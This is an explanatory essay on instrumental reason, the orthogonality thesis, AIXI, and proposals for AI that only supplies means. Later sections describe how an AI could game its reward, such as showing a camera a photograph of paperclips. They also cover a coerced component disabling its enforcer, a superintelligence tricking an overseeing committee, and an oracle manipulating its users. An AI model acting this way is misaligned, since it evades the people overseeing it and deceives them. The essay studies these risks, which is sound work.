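# Instrumentalism about reason, the orthogonality thesis and the hope for AI that only supplies means

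## What it means to say that reason only finds means

Instrumentalism about practical reason is the view that reason can select means to an end but cannot set the end. Practical reason is reasoning about what to do rather than about what is true. A person who wants to be in Paris can reason well or badly about trains and flights, but on this view the goal of being in Paris comes from something other than reason, usually desire. Older traditions gave reason a larger role. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* (Stewart 2008) quotes the German philosopher Max Horkheimer as saying that reason once meant grasping the eternal ideas that were to serve as human goals, and that its essential work is now to find means for whatever goals people happen to adopt.

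Few philosophers doubt that being rational includes taking the means to one's ends, but they disagree about whether it includes anything more. If it doesn't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* points out, then a person need not be irrational in refusing to act morally when doing so wouldn't serve their ends. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, philosophers once commonly held that rationality consists only in taking the means to one's ends, and many now reject this.

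Writers on artificial intelligence also use this view to support two conclusions. One is the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, an extremely capable machine could have goals that include nothing humans value. The other, more hopeful conclusion is that engineers could build an AI that works out means and leaves the ends to people.

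### Hume, Russell and Simon

The usual source for instrumentalism is David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and cannot oppose passion, his word for desires and emotions of every kind. He divides reasoning into two sorts, one about abstract relations and the other about causes and effects. Abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, moves nobody by itself; a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Reasoning about causes and effects directs an impulse that already exists. The prospect of pleasure or pain makes a person want or shun a thing, and the feeling then spreads to whatever the person believes will cause or prevent that thing. Someone indifferent to both the cause and the effect would not be moved by learning that they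 are connected. Hume infers that reason, having no impulse of its own, cannot hold back a passion, and so it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume then gives a separate argument that passions cannot be contrary to reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. Anger and thirst represent nothing and are just states a person is in, like being more than five feet tall. They therefore cannot conflict with truth, which for Hume is the only way of conflicting with reason. He allows that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases the fault lies in the judgement, and the passion gives way once the judgement improves. A man stops longing for a fruit, for example, when he learns that it tastes bad.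 Where no false belief is involved, Hume thinks it "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

An obvious objection is that people often feel reason opposing their desires. Hume answers that some passions, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. When reason seems to overrule a passion, he thinks a calm passion is overruling a more violent one.

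Scholars dispute whether Hume was an instrumentalist in the modern sense. The idea that rational action consists in satisfying one's desires as efficiently as possible is now common in economics and decision theory. Piper's *Hume on Rational Final Ends* traces it to the *Treatise* but notes that many Hume scholars deny he held it. *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) goes further and reads his arguments as a case against all practical reason, including instrumental reason. *What's Special about Humeanism* treats the modern theories as descendants of his, which seems a sensible way to leave the question, since the debates about AI draw on the modern theories.

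Bertrand Russell (1954), in *Human Society In Ethics And Politics*, restates the view more confidently than Hume. Critics had accused him of overrating reason in human affairs, and he replied that they had misunderstood the word. Reason, he says, signifies "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve" and has nothing to do with choosing ends. It helps someone who wishes to fly to New York choose the New York plane over the one for Constantinople. Russell holds that only desires, emotions and passions can cause action, but that strong passion need not spoil the planning. The Count of Monte Cristo, hero of Dumas's novel of revenge, is full of hatred and picks his means superbly. Russell denies that the Count's aims are irrational, because he thinks no aim is irrational unless it is impossible to achieve. This was one of several positions Russell took over his life, and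 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* discusses the book under the heading "Russell's Humean Wobble".

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, also held that reason only finds means. He was a social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, largely for his work on the limits of human rationality. He and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, an early program meant to simulate human reasoning in general terms. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reproduces the part of its flow chart for "means-end analysis", in which the program compares its present situation with a goal the user supplies, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that would reduce it.

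Simon (1983), in *Reason in Human Affairs*, describes human reason in much the same way, as "wholly instrumental", a gun for hire that people can employ for any goals they have, good or bad. He argues for this from logic, whereas Hume argued from psychology. Conclusions need premises, and no set of premises about what is the case yields a conclusion about what ought to be. Reasoning about action therefore has to start from some values, and any attempt to justify those by logic relies on further values that need justifying too.

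Simon tests this on Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. He suggests that if Hitler's supposed facts were true, much of what the Nazis did would fit the aim of German security and welfare reasonably well. Correcting those facts would therefore refute a good part of the book, but some disagreement would remain, because Hitler cared about a "we" that consisted of Germans and thought any treatment of outsiders permissible if it served that group. Simon regards who belongs to the "we" as a basic assumption about good and evil, which better facts or logic will not settle in any obvious way. He concludes that the main defence against Nazism was contrary factual beliefs and contrary values, and that reason was not and could not have been the main defence.

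He leaves room for argument about most everyday values, because most are means to something else. Even "Live within your income" can be disputed, since a student may be right to borrow to finish a degree.

Simon's regress argument has a gap, though. He applies it to facts as well as values, since axioms, rules of inference and observations also lack a final justification by reasoning. Few people infer from this that no belief is irrational. If some beliefs can be unreasonable despite unsupported starting points, some ends may be too. Showing that ends are different requires something further, such as Hume's argument that passions represent nothing.

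### Three claims that come apart

In these passages three claims travel together:

- No end is irrational in itself. This is a claim about criticism. People can fault a choice of means, or a belief behind it, and never the end alone.
- Belief without desire moves nobody. Philosophers know this as the Humean theory of motivation, and it concerns what causes action.
- The parts of a mind that predict and plan work the same whatever goal they serve, so someone could build or improve them independently of the goal. This is separability, a claim about how minds can be constructed.

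A philosopher can accept the Humean theory of motivation and still hold that some desires are irrational. They might say that cruelty for its own sake needs a desire to drive it, but that no reasonable person would have that desire. Someone else might think that all ends are beyond rational criticism, yet believe that a bare thought such as "I promised" sometimes moves people to act. Hume defends the theory of motivation with his argument about impulses, and the claim that ends are beyond rational criticism with his argument about representation. Separability concerns neither what anyone ought to want nor what moves human beings, so an engineer could accept it and still think that a machine devoted to paperclips had a stupid goal.

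Most criticism of instrumentalism targets the claim that no end is irrational. For example, Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that without norms for adopting ends, there could be no requirement to take the means to those ends.

Both conclusions about AI depend mainly on separability. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of ability and goal are possible, so proving that making paperclips is an irrational end would not show that an excellent planner could not pursue it. The hope for an AI that only supplies means also requires that designers can put people's ends into a capable system and have it keep serving those ends.

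The Humean theory of motivation bears on whether an AI's goals would stay the same as its knowledge grew. If the theory is false, a system that learned enough might come to believe that its goal was worthless, and that belief might redirect it even if it had no prior desire to do what is worthwhile. The claim that no end is irrational bears instead on what, if anything, of value would be missing from an AI that never judged the ends it served.

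### Predictions and goals in one formula

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives separability an exact form. An agent is considering an action *a*, and several outcomes *s* might follow from it. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) U(s)

P(s | a) is the probability that outcome *s* follows if the agent takes action *a*. U(s), the utility of *s*, is a number representing how strongly the agent prefers that outcome. An action's score is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the rational agent takes the action with the highest score. P contains everything the agent expects of the world, and U contains its goal.

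Suppose a planner can run one of two production lines for a day. Line 1 yields 100 pumps with probability 0.9, and line 2 yields 500 paperclips with probability 0.8. A line that fails yields nothing.

| Action | Prediction | Score if U counts pumps | Score if U counts paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run line 1 | 100 pumps, probability 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0 |
| Run line 2 | 500 paperclips, probability 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 × 500 = 400 |

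The planner that counts pumps runs line 1, while the planner that counts paperclips runs line 2, even though they make the same predictions about everything that would happen in the factory.

Better predictions help with either goal. If the planner discovers that an oil change raises both probabilities to 0.95, the best score for pumps rises from 90 to 95 and the best score for paperclips from 400 to 475. Predictions also help with a mixed goal, such as one that counts a paperclip as 1 and a pump as *w*. With the original probabilities, line 1 scores 90*w* and line 2 scores 400, so line 1 is better whenever *w* is more than about 4.4. The planner can calculate that threshold from its predictions but cannot derive *w* from them.

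Hume's two kinds of unreasonable passion are both mistakes in P here. A planner that wrongly believes line 1 makes paperclips will run the wrong line, and an engineer can correct it by showing it the output. But no observation of the lines would show that counting paperclips was a mistake.

The expected-utility formula shows that an agent's goals can coherently be described as separate from its reasoning. It is weaker evidence about any actual mind, because the separation is built into the formula. Simon admired expected-utility theory but observed that it doesn't explain where the agent's values come from. He also maintained that nobody could apply it literally to a human life, which offers too many options and futures for anyone to survey. In the people he described, thinking about buying a car brings some values to mind and pushes others out, so what they want at a given moment depends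 partly on what they are attending to. Goals can also affect what an agent knows. A planner with limited computing power that cares only about pumps has little reason to estimate how reliable the paperclip line is, so over time it will know mostly what matters for pumps. Neither point shows that a given goal and a given level of ability cannot go together, but both make the separation less clean than the formula implies.

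AI researchers still adopted the formula as a working picture of an agent. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the common design, in which a system has or learns a model of what its actions will bring about, and a utility function scores the results. *'Hard AI Crime'* quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition of a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. Using such a model does not commit anyone to instrumentalism. *Gift Game Metatheory* makes this point about game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose. It distinguishes the methodological assumption that the theory covers only instrumental reasoning from the difficult philosophical thesis that rationality itself is only instrumental.

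### Final goals, instrumental goals and intelligence

U scores outcomes that the agent values for their own sake. These are its final goals, which some writers call terminal goals. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues as a step towards something else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives examples of final goals from philosophy. A hedonist's final goal may be happiness, while a deontologist, who judges actions by rules and duties, may say that the highest good is to act according to a moral law.

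Suppose that line 1 in the factory is broken and someone offers to repair it. A planner that counts pumps can expect 90 of them if the line works and none if it doesn't, so the repair is worth up to 90 pumps to that planner. The repair is worth nothing to a planner that counts paperclips. Neither planner cares about the repair for its own sake, and the first would lose interest if it learned that the repair would not get the line running. Hume noticed this feature of instrumental goals. He called willing an action as a means "secondary" and said that it stops when the person finds that the action will not produce the effect.

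Whether a goal is final depends on whose goal it is. The factory's owner may want pumps only for the money, while the planner's utility function counts only pumps. A machine's final goal usually comes from someone outside it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes AI systems as artefacts with imposed ends, whose instrumental goals follow by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning that certain things must happen first if the end is to come about.

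The same division shapes a widely used definition of intelligence, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled in 2007 from more than seventy earlier ones. Müller and Cannon (2021) quote it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A chess program that beats every human player ranks low on this measure because it achieves its goal in only one environment. The content of an agent's goals doesn't affect its ranking, so wanting paperclips rather than justice would not make it less intelligent.

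Müller and Cannon also point out how much stability this way of thinking assumes. In the formal models that researchers use for highly intelligent agents, someone sets a reward function, a rule that scores how well the agent is doing, and a more intelligent agent earns more reward across more environments. The agent never revises the function. They argue that the orthogonality thesis depends on the objective coming from outside and staying the same however good the system becomes at reaching it. This is a demanding form of separability, because it has to hold throughout the system's improvement as well as when someone first switches it on. Legg and Hutter's definition does not establish this. It only leaves judging ends out of what the word "intelligence" measures, and whether a system that became very good at achieving goals would also start to judge them is a separate question.

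## Why a superintelligence could have almost any goal

A superintelligence would outperform the best human beings at almost every intellectual task. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that people tend to attribute human motives to it, such as ambition or kindness, without grounds for doing so. He thinks human minds fill only a small corner of the space of possible minds, so that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in it. An alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

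Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". On a graph with intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles, more or less every point would represent an agent that could exist in principle.

### From planning to agents

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He argues that an intelligent agent searches for the plan that would best achieve a goal, and it can run that search for any goal, as the factory planner could for pumps or paperclips. Getting better at the search therefore doesn't require any particular goal. So for almost any level of skill and almost any goal, there is a possible agent that combines them.

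The last step works only if an agent's goal can be separated from its intelligence. A search procedure has no goal until someone supplies one, but an agent must have a goal, act on it and keep it as it learns. A critic could agree that search is neutral between goals and still expect an agent that wanted paperclips to give them up for something better once it understood enough.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to have very complex motives, because these take up memory. For a motive to count as an agent's own, it also has to play a part in the agent's decisions, which takes processing power. And a mind that could modify itself and urgently wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

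In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints weak. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that he dropped the word "weak" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and argues that the exceptions defeat the thesis as he words it, because for any limited mind there are countless goals too complex for it to hold and countless others that would undermine themselves. The essay still accepts that goals could vary far more than our experience of people and animals suggests. That is enough for Bostrom's main use of the thesis, since a superintelligence would have plenty of memory for complex goals, and a machine that wants paperclips has good reason to stay intelligent.

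Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, writes more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples uses Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent system of reasoning with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. An agent might want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. Becoming more intelligent would not help, because the statement it had to prove would change too.

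Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He argues that, with these exceptions, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He does not claim that an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

### If beliefs can motivate by themselves

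According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs alone cannot move an agent to act. If the theory is true, a machine intelligent enough to have true beliefs about what is good could still keep making paperclips, though a critic might expect those beliefs to make it stop. Bostrom says the theory can support the orthogonality thesis in this way. But philosophers dispute the theory, so he adds that the thesis does not presuppose it, and describes three ways the thesis could be true even if the theory were false.

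Even if beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them. Suppose a machine comes to believe that it ought to spare a forest, and this belief alone gives it some inclination to do so. If its desire for paperclips is much stronger, it will cut the forest down anyway. Similarly, many people who think they should stop smoking, and feel some motivation to stop, go on smoking. This argument works unless moral beliefs always override desires or remove the ones that compete with them.

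Bostrom also suggests that a system could become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate action. A machine that has to predict people needs to know what they consider wrong, but it can learn this as a fact about people without forming a view about what is wrong. This answer is weaker if ordinary reasoning can discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, because a system that reasoned better than any human would then be well placed to find them.

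Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that engineers might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. It is hard to see what a goal would be in such a system, but Armstrong offers an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens therefore has making ice cream as one of its goals. However, Bostrom adds the condition that someone could build the system to pursue any given final goal. This condition is very nearly the orthogonality thesis itself, so the suggestion removes an obstacle to the thesis but gives it little independent support.

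Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, draws even less on Hume. His *Orthogonality Thesis* relies only on the observation that people can separate questions of simple fact from questions about what is better. How many paperclips an action would produce is a question of fact, and so is which action would produce a large number of them. He describes a paperclip maximiser that answers only questions like these. It never considers value, so when it takes a person apart for their atoms, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. This explains why a true moral argument might have no effect on such a machine. Yudkowsky's example leaves open whether a very capable machine could work this way throughout, which is again the question of separability.

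### Why the thesis is about intelligence

Bostrom writes "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers take "rationality" to include having sensible ends. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, though once Tuesday arrives he minds the suffering like anyone else.

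Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man might still be excellent at working out how to get what he prefers. He likewise allows that there may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and be moved by, but a machine could lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be a superb planner. He chooses the narrower word because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can greatly influence the world whether or not its ends are reasonable.

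Defining intelligence as skill at prediction and planning protects the orthogonality thesis from much of the philosophical argument about reason, since a critic has to show that a paperclip maximiser would be worse at prediction or planning.

### Agents that accept any reward

Bostrom's argument is mostly defensive. Armstrong tries to describe highly intelligent agents that could have any goal, beginning with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its surroundings might respond, and chooses the policy π (a rule for what to do after any history) that maximises

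Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

Here ν is a hypothesis, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. V(π, ν) is the reward the agent would expect to collect by following π if ν were true, with later rewards counting for less. Simpler hypotheses get more weight. One whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 as much weight.

Armstrong argues that people can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and that AIXI will pursue whatever signal it receives. He calls AIXI the theoretically best agent of its kind and concludes that the orthogonality thesis seems true in this extreme case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, although another agent may beat it in a particular environment.

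No computer can run AIXI, as Hutter acknowledges in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even approach AIXI's choices by revising its answer for as long as necessary. This is partly because, although the agent can take either of two equally good actions, it may be impossible to find out whether they are exactly equal. A program that keeps revising its answer can approach the choices of an agent that settles for slightly less than the best expected reward. Armstrong also mentions computable relatives of AIXI, but they need enormous computing resources.

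Whether AIXI is the best agent depends on how one assigns the weights, which are based on program length and so vary with the machine that runs the programs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI perform very poorly. For any fixed policy, however foolish, they construct weights under which AIXI is nearly certain that departing from the policy will bring zero reward for ever. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and AIXI is 99% confident of this. It then expects a reward of at most 0.01 from departing, so it sticks to the policy as long as the policy promises more than that, and it never learns that its belief is false. When Leike and Hutter use other weights to measure its intelligence, such an agent can score close to the minimum. AIXI can still be given any reward, but the result makes it less clear that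 AIXI is an example of supreme intelligence.

Maximizing a reward is also different from pursuing a goal in the world. If AIXI gets its reward from a camera that counts paperclips, it will do whatever raises the count, which may include holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens. Yudkowsky similarly says that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, can only care about functions of its sensory data, and that making it care about creating huge diamonds would not be easy.

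Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, partly close this gap. They replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations, and prove that a best policy exists whenever the function is continuous. Continuity here means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the score. In one of their examples, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. No best policy exists, because pressing later always earns more but never pressing earns nothing. The utility in this wider model still depends on what the agent does and observes, not directly on the state of the world.

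AIXI counts against the view that every possible mind of great ability must end up with the same values, since nothing in its formula favours one reward over another. AIXI doesn't show that anyone could build a paperclip maximiser, but Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason why an agent that maximises worthwhile happiness should have a practical counterpart while one that maximises paperclips does not.

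Armstrong uses a thought experiment to try to extend the argument from an ideal agent to a physical one. He imagines an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue a given goal as well as possible. If the agent could produce such a design, he says, the machine is possible, even though its designer isn't. But the best physical machine for a goal might still be a poor one if something about the goal limits its abilities. The thought experiment doesn't rule this out, so it is less convincing to someone who already suspects such a limit.

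### Swapping goals and holding a gun

Armstrong's arguments about machines of roughly human ability are more practical. The simplest is that some designs have orthogonality built in. If an AI works by maximising a utility function that its programmers wrote, they can replace that function without changing how the AI plans and predicts. He calls the thesis trivially true for these designs.

This argument is convincing for an AI whose utility function is a working part of its program. It isn't enough that an observer can describe the AI's behaviour with such a function. Armstrong notes that neural networks and human beings do not have a clear, separate function of this sort, and he looks for other arguments to cover them. *orthogonality is expensive* argues that completely separating goals from a general intelligence is also very inefficient, and that real architectures will trade some generality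 for efficiency at particular tasks.

Another argument starts from the variety of human goals. If a person has ever had a goal, however strange, a digital copy of that person's brain would have it too, so an AI with that goal is possible if such copies are possible. Armstrong suggests that engineers could then use rewards to push the goal further, or even replace a charity worker's devotion to saving lives with one to paperclips. He admits that this kind of change to goals is more speculative.

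In Armstrong's most inventive argument, someone holds a gun to your head and gives you orders. Your final goal is to avoid being shot, and your instrumental goals are whatever the person orders, so you will take great care over the smallest details of tasks that don't interest you. The threat has not changed your intelligence. Human instrumental goals are much more varied than human final goals, so turning instrumental goals into final ones would greatly widen the range of possible AIs. Armstrong proposes to build a machine that contains both the threat and the one threatened. One component measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if progress stops. The rest is as intelligent as a human and values its survival above everything else. The machine as a whole then pursues the goal that the first component measures.

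The weakness of this arrangement is that the threatened component still has its own final goal, so it would usually disable the component threatening it if it could. The arrangement works only while the enforcing component can detect cheating and protect itself, which becomes harder as the threatened one becomes more intelligent. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike component would soon adopt the imposed goals as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. That would solve the problem, but it depends on a human tendency that other minds may not share. The argument is therefore fairly persuasive at human-level intelligence and less so for a superintelligence.

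Yudkowsky uses payment for a related purpose and avoids this problem. Suppose aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and they wouldn't forget to grow food in the meantime. He infers that planning for paperclips is an ordinary intellectual problem, so some possible agent solves it because it wants paperclips. This is his weak form of the thesis. The strong form says further that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that having the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because a mental defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are. The paid planners wouldn't need the defect, since they have a sensible reason to continue. Neither form covers goals that nobody could achieve for any payment,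 such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

### What a denier has to accept

When Armstrong posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* online, he explained that he was writing against the instinct that a sufficiently smart AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He wanted people who believe this to give positive arguments for it. To that end he lists what someone must accept about at least one goal, G, if they deny the thesis for agents that could exist in our world:

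- No efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G.
- A being with unlimited intelligence and resources that had goal G would fail if it tried to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and vast knowledge of AI.
- Such a society could not achieve G by its own efforts, and nor could any alien society.
- No training by reinforcement and no evolutionary pressure could produce a highly efficient agent that pursued G.

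Armstrong says that the later claims all follow from the first and show how strong it is. He thinks the one about a human society achieving G contradicts everything we know about human nature. The list is effective against anyone who claims that a well-resourced effort to make paperclips must fail. It is less effective against a critic who expects a wise machine to abandon paperclips, because a society that makes them for a reward wants the reward, not the paperclips. The list shows that intelligent beings can pursue G very competently, but it leaves some room to doubt that they would want G for its own sake after thinking hard about it.

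Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligent machines that people might actually build, because the process that produces them might be unable to give them some goals. The weaker of two rival views, which he calls incompleteness, is that there are large categories of goals no superintelligence designed by humans could have. The stronger, which he calls convergence, is that all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals.

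He finds convergence very implausible. A builder with bad aims would try to prevent its machine from drifting towards good ones, and convergence requires that almost every such attempt fail, even when the builder anticipates the drift. He adds that the difficulty of giving a machine the goals its builders intend doesn't support convergence, because a machine that fails to acquire those goals might end up with any of a wide range of others.

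His case against incompleteness is weaker, as he admits. It relies on an argument from question-answering machines and on several devices for controlling a superintelligence. For example, a large committee of human-level AIs with goal G could check everything it did, though he concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is capable enough to trick any committee. Or someone might persuade a kindly superintelligence to serve G for a day in return for a large reward, switch it off before giving the reward, and start again the next day with a fresh copy. He says that tricks like these may or may not work, but that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that none ever would. That overstates the burden, because someone who believes only in incompleteness needs the tricks to fail for some goals and can accept that they work for many others.

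### Possible goals and likely goals

All these arguments concern what could exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that people who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. Armstrong says his results make the thesis more likely to hold for machines humans could build, but do not prove that it does. He thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

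The thesis is about which goals a superintelligence could have, and it doesn't tell us how likely each goal is. It is easy to misread partly because "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated in statistics, which suggests that knowing how intelligent a machine is would give no information about its goals. Armstrong defends a version on which, at each level of ability, there is "extremely little constraint" on an AI's final goals, and that phrase invites the same reading. Readers may then conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly have a dangerous goal, because only a sliver of the enormous space of possible goals is safe for people. This would follow if developers picked goals at random, but they choose training data and objectives, test the results and discard systems they dislike. Whether these methods are accurate enough is an empirical question that the thesis doesn't settle.

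The argument from counting possible minds has the same limitation. Yudkowsky observes that if a million bits describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He concedes that the argument is "exceptionally generic" and would apply to any mental property. It may support the claim that some possible mind is a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't show how often people would build one.

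Some critics of the orthogonality thesis dispute how likely strange goals are, not whether they are possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead directly to greater intelligence and more options have a systematic advantage. On this view, such agents are unlikely to end up valuing either paperclips or human morality, though a paperclip maximiser may still be possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation of intelligence and values. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That is good evidence about organisms, and Bostrom also expects evolved creatures to share many motives. But it is evidence against artificial minds with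 strange goals only to the extent that the process that produces them resembles evolution.

The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't show that AI is dangerous. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it modestly, as the claim that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. The argument for catastrophe also needs the premises that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power (instrumental convergence) and that a superhuman agent seeking power would be catastrophic for humanity. The probability of catastrophe then depends on how likely developers are to produce a system with a dangerous goal.

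The orthogonality thesis applies to benevolent goals as much as to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky says it matters for policy for two reasons: it is possible to build a nice AI, and if people try to build one and get it wrong, the AI will not automatically decide to be nice.

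## How an AI could supply means and leave the ends to people

The British mathematician I. J. Good was one of the first people to describe a machine more intelligent than its makers. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. It would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

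Good had already considered what a docile machine might be like in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that an explosion of machine intelligence might lead to a utopia or to human extinction, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) wrote of "futuristic oracles", and thought there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Some researchers still want an AI that only answers questions, while others want one that acts in the world with the aim of serving people.

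The argument for either kind of machine starts from the same premise as Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis, that planning works the same way for any goal. If so, a planner can take its goal from outside, and people can supply the goal while the machine looks for the means. But building such a machine requires a stronger separation between planning and goals than the orthogonality thesis does, because engineers have to get the intended goal into an actual machine, and the machine must not pick up competing goals in the process.

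### Drexler's argument from orthogonality

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, bases the hope for AI that only supplies means on the orthogonality thesis. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he writes that "intelligence and goals are orthogonal dimensions". He infers that a system could be excellent at reasoning and planning without having goals of its own or doing anything unprompted.

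Bostrom claims that intelligent agents could have almost any final goal, which doesn't imply that they could have none. Drexler therefore needs a further argument that intelligence can exist without goals, and he bases it on the difference between evolution and machine learning.

Evolution selects whole organisms. One that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so every mental ability in animals arose because it helped them, or their genes, to survive. Machine learning developers instead select a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture and the training methods. They keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about, and the system's own survival is not part of the training objective. An organism must act to live, but an AI can sit idle indefinitely until someone needs it. Drexler calls the usual result "responsive agency", in which a system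 applies its intelligence when given a task or a role. He compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, where people chose cattle for docility and dogs for companionship.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has also argued that people wrongly expect intelligence to bring an animal's drives with it, as have the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a joint argument. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who takes up Drexler's essay, blames the word "goal". He says it covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and come with an impulse towards self-preservation, and the narrow targets that people program into machines.

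Drexler's account gives a good reason not to expect an AI to fear death merely because it is intelligent. It is weaker evidence that AI systems have no goals, which he does not quite claim. He says language models learn from text by people who value survival and seek power, so a model can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts it to. Goal-directed behaviour can also come from reinforcement learning (training by reward), from architectures that maintain goals over time, or from companies' pursuit of profit. Drexler thinks designers can deal with these causes because they depend on particular choices. He later admitted, in a note to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that the essay's title drops important qualifiers.

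In January 2026, Drexler revised the essay, renamed it *The Resource Frame* and added an argument about the burden of proof (Drexler 2026). Someone who thinks that capable AI is bound to become dangerously autonomous makes a claim about every sufficiently capable system, so Drexler has to show only that some designs remain bounded and steerable. He is right about the logic, but the existence of a safe design doesn't show that developers will choose it.

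He is more worried about systems that become very good at pleasing people. His example is social media algorithms, which cause addiction and polarisation by doing exactly what their makers selected them to do. Even an AI that supplied means perfectly could therefore do harm if it served what people appear to want at a given moment.

### An adviser that answers questions

The simplest way to leave ends to people is to build an AI that doesn't act. The factory owner asks what each production line would yield, the AI predicts the yields, and the owner decides which line to run. In the expected-utility formula, the AI supplies the probabilities and the owner supplies the utilities, which never have to be given to the AI.

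In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine a version they call an Oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later warned that an oracle whose goal was a good record of correct answers might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. He also warned that even an oracle that worked as intended would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

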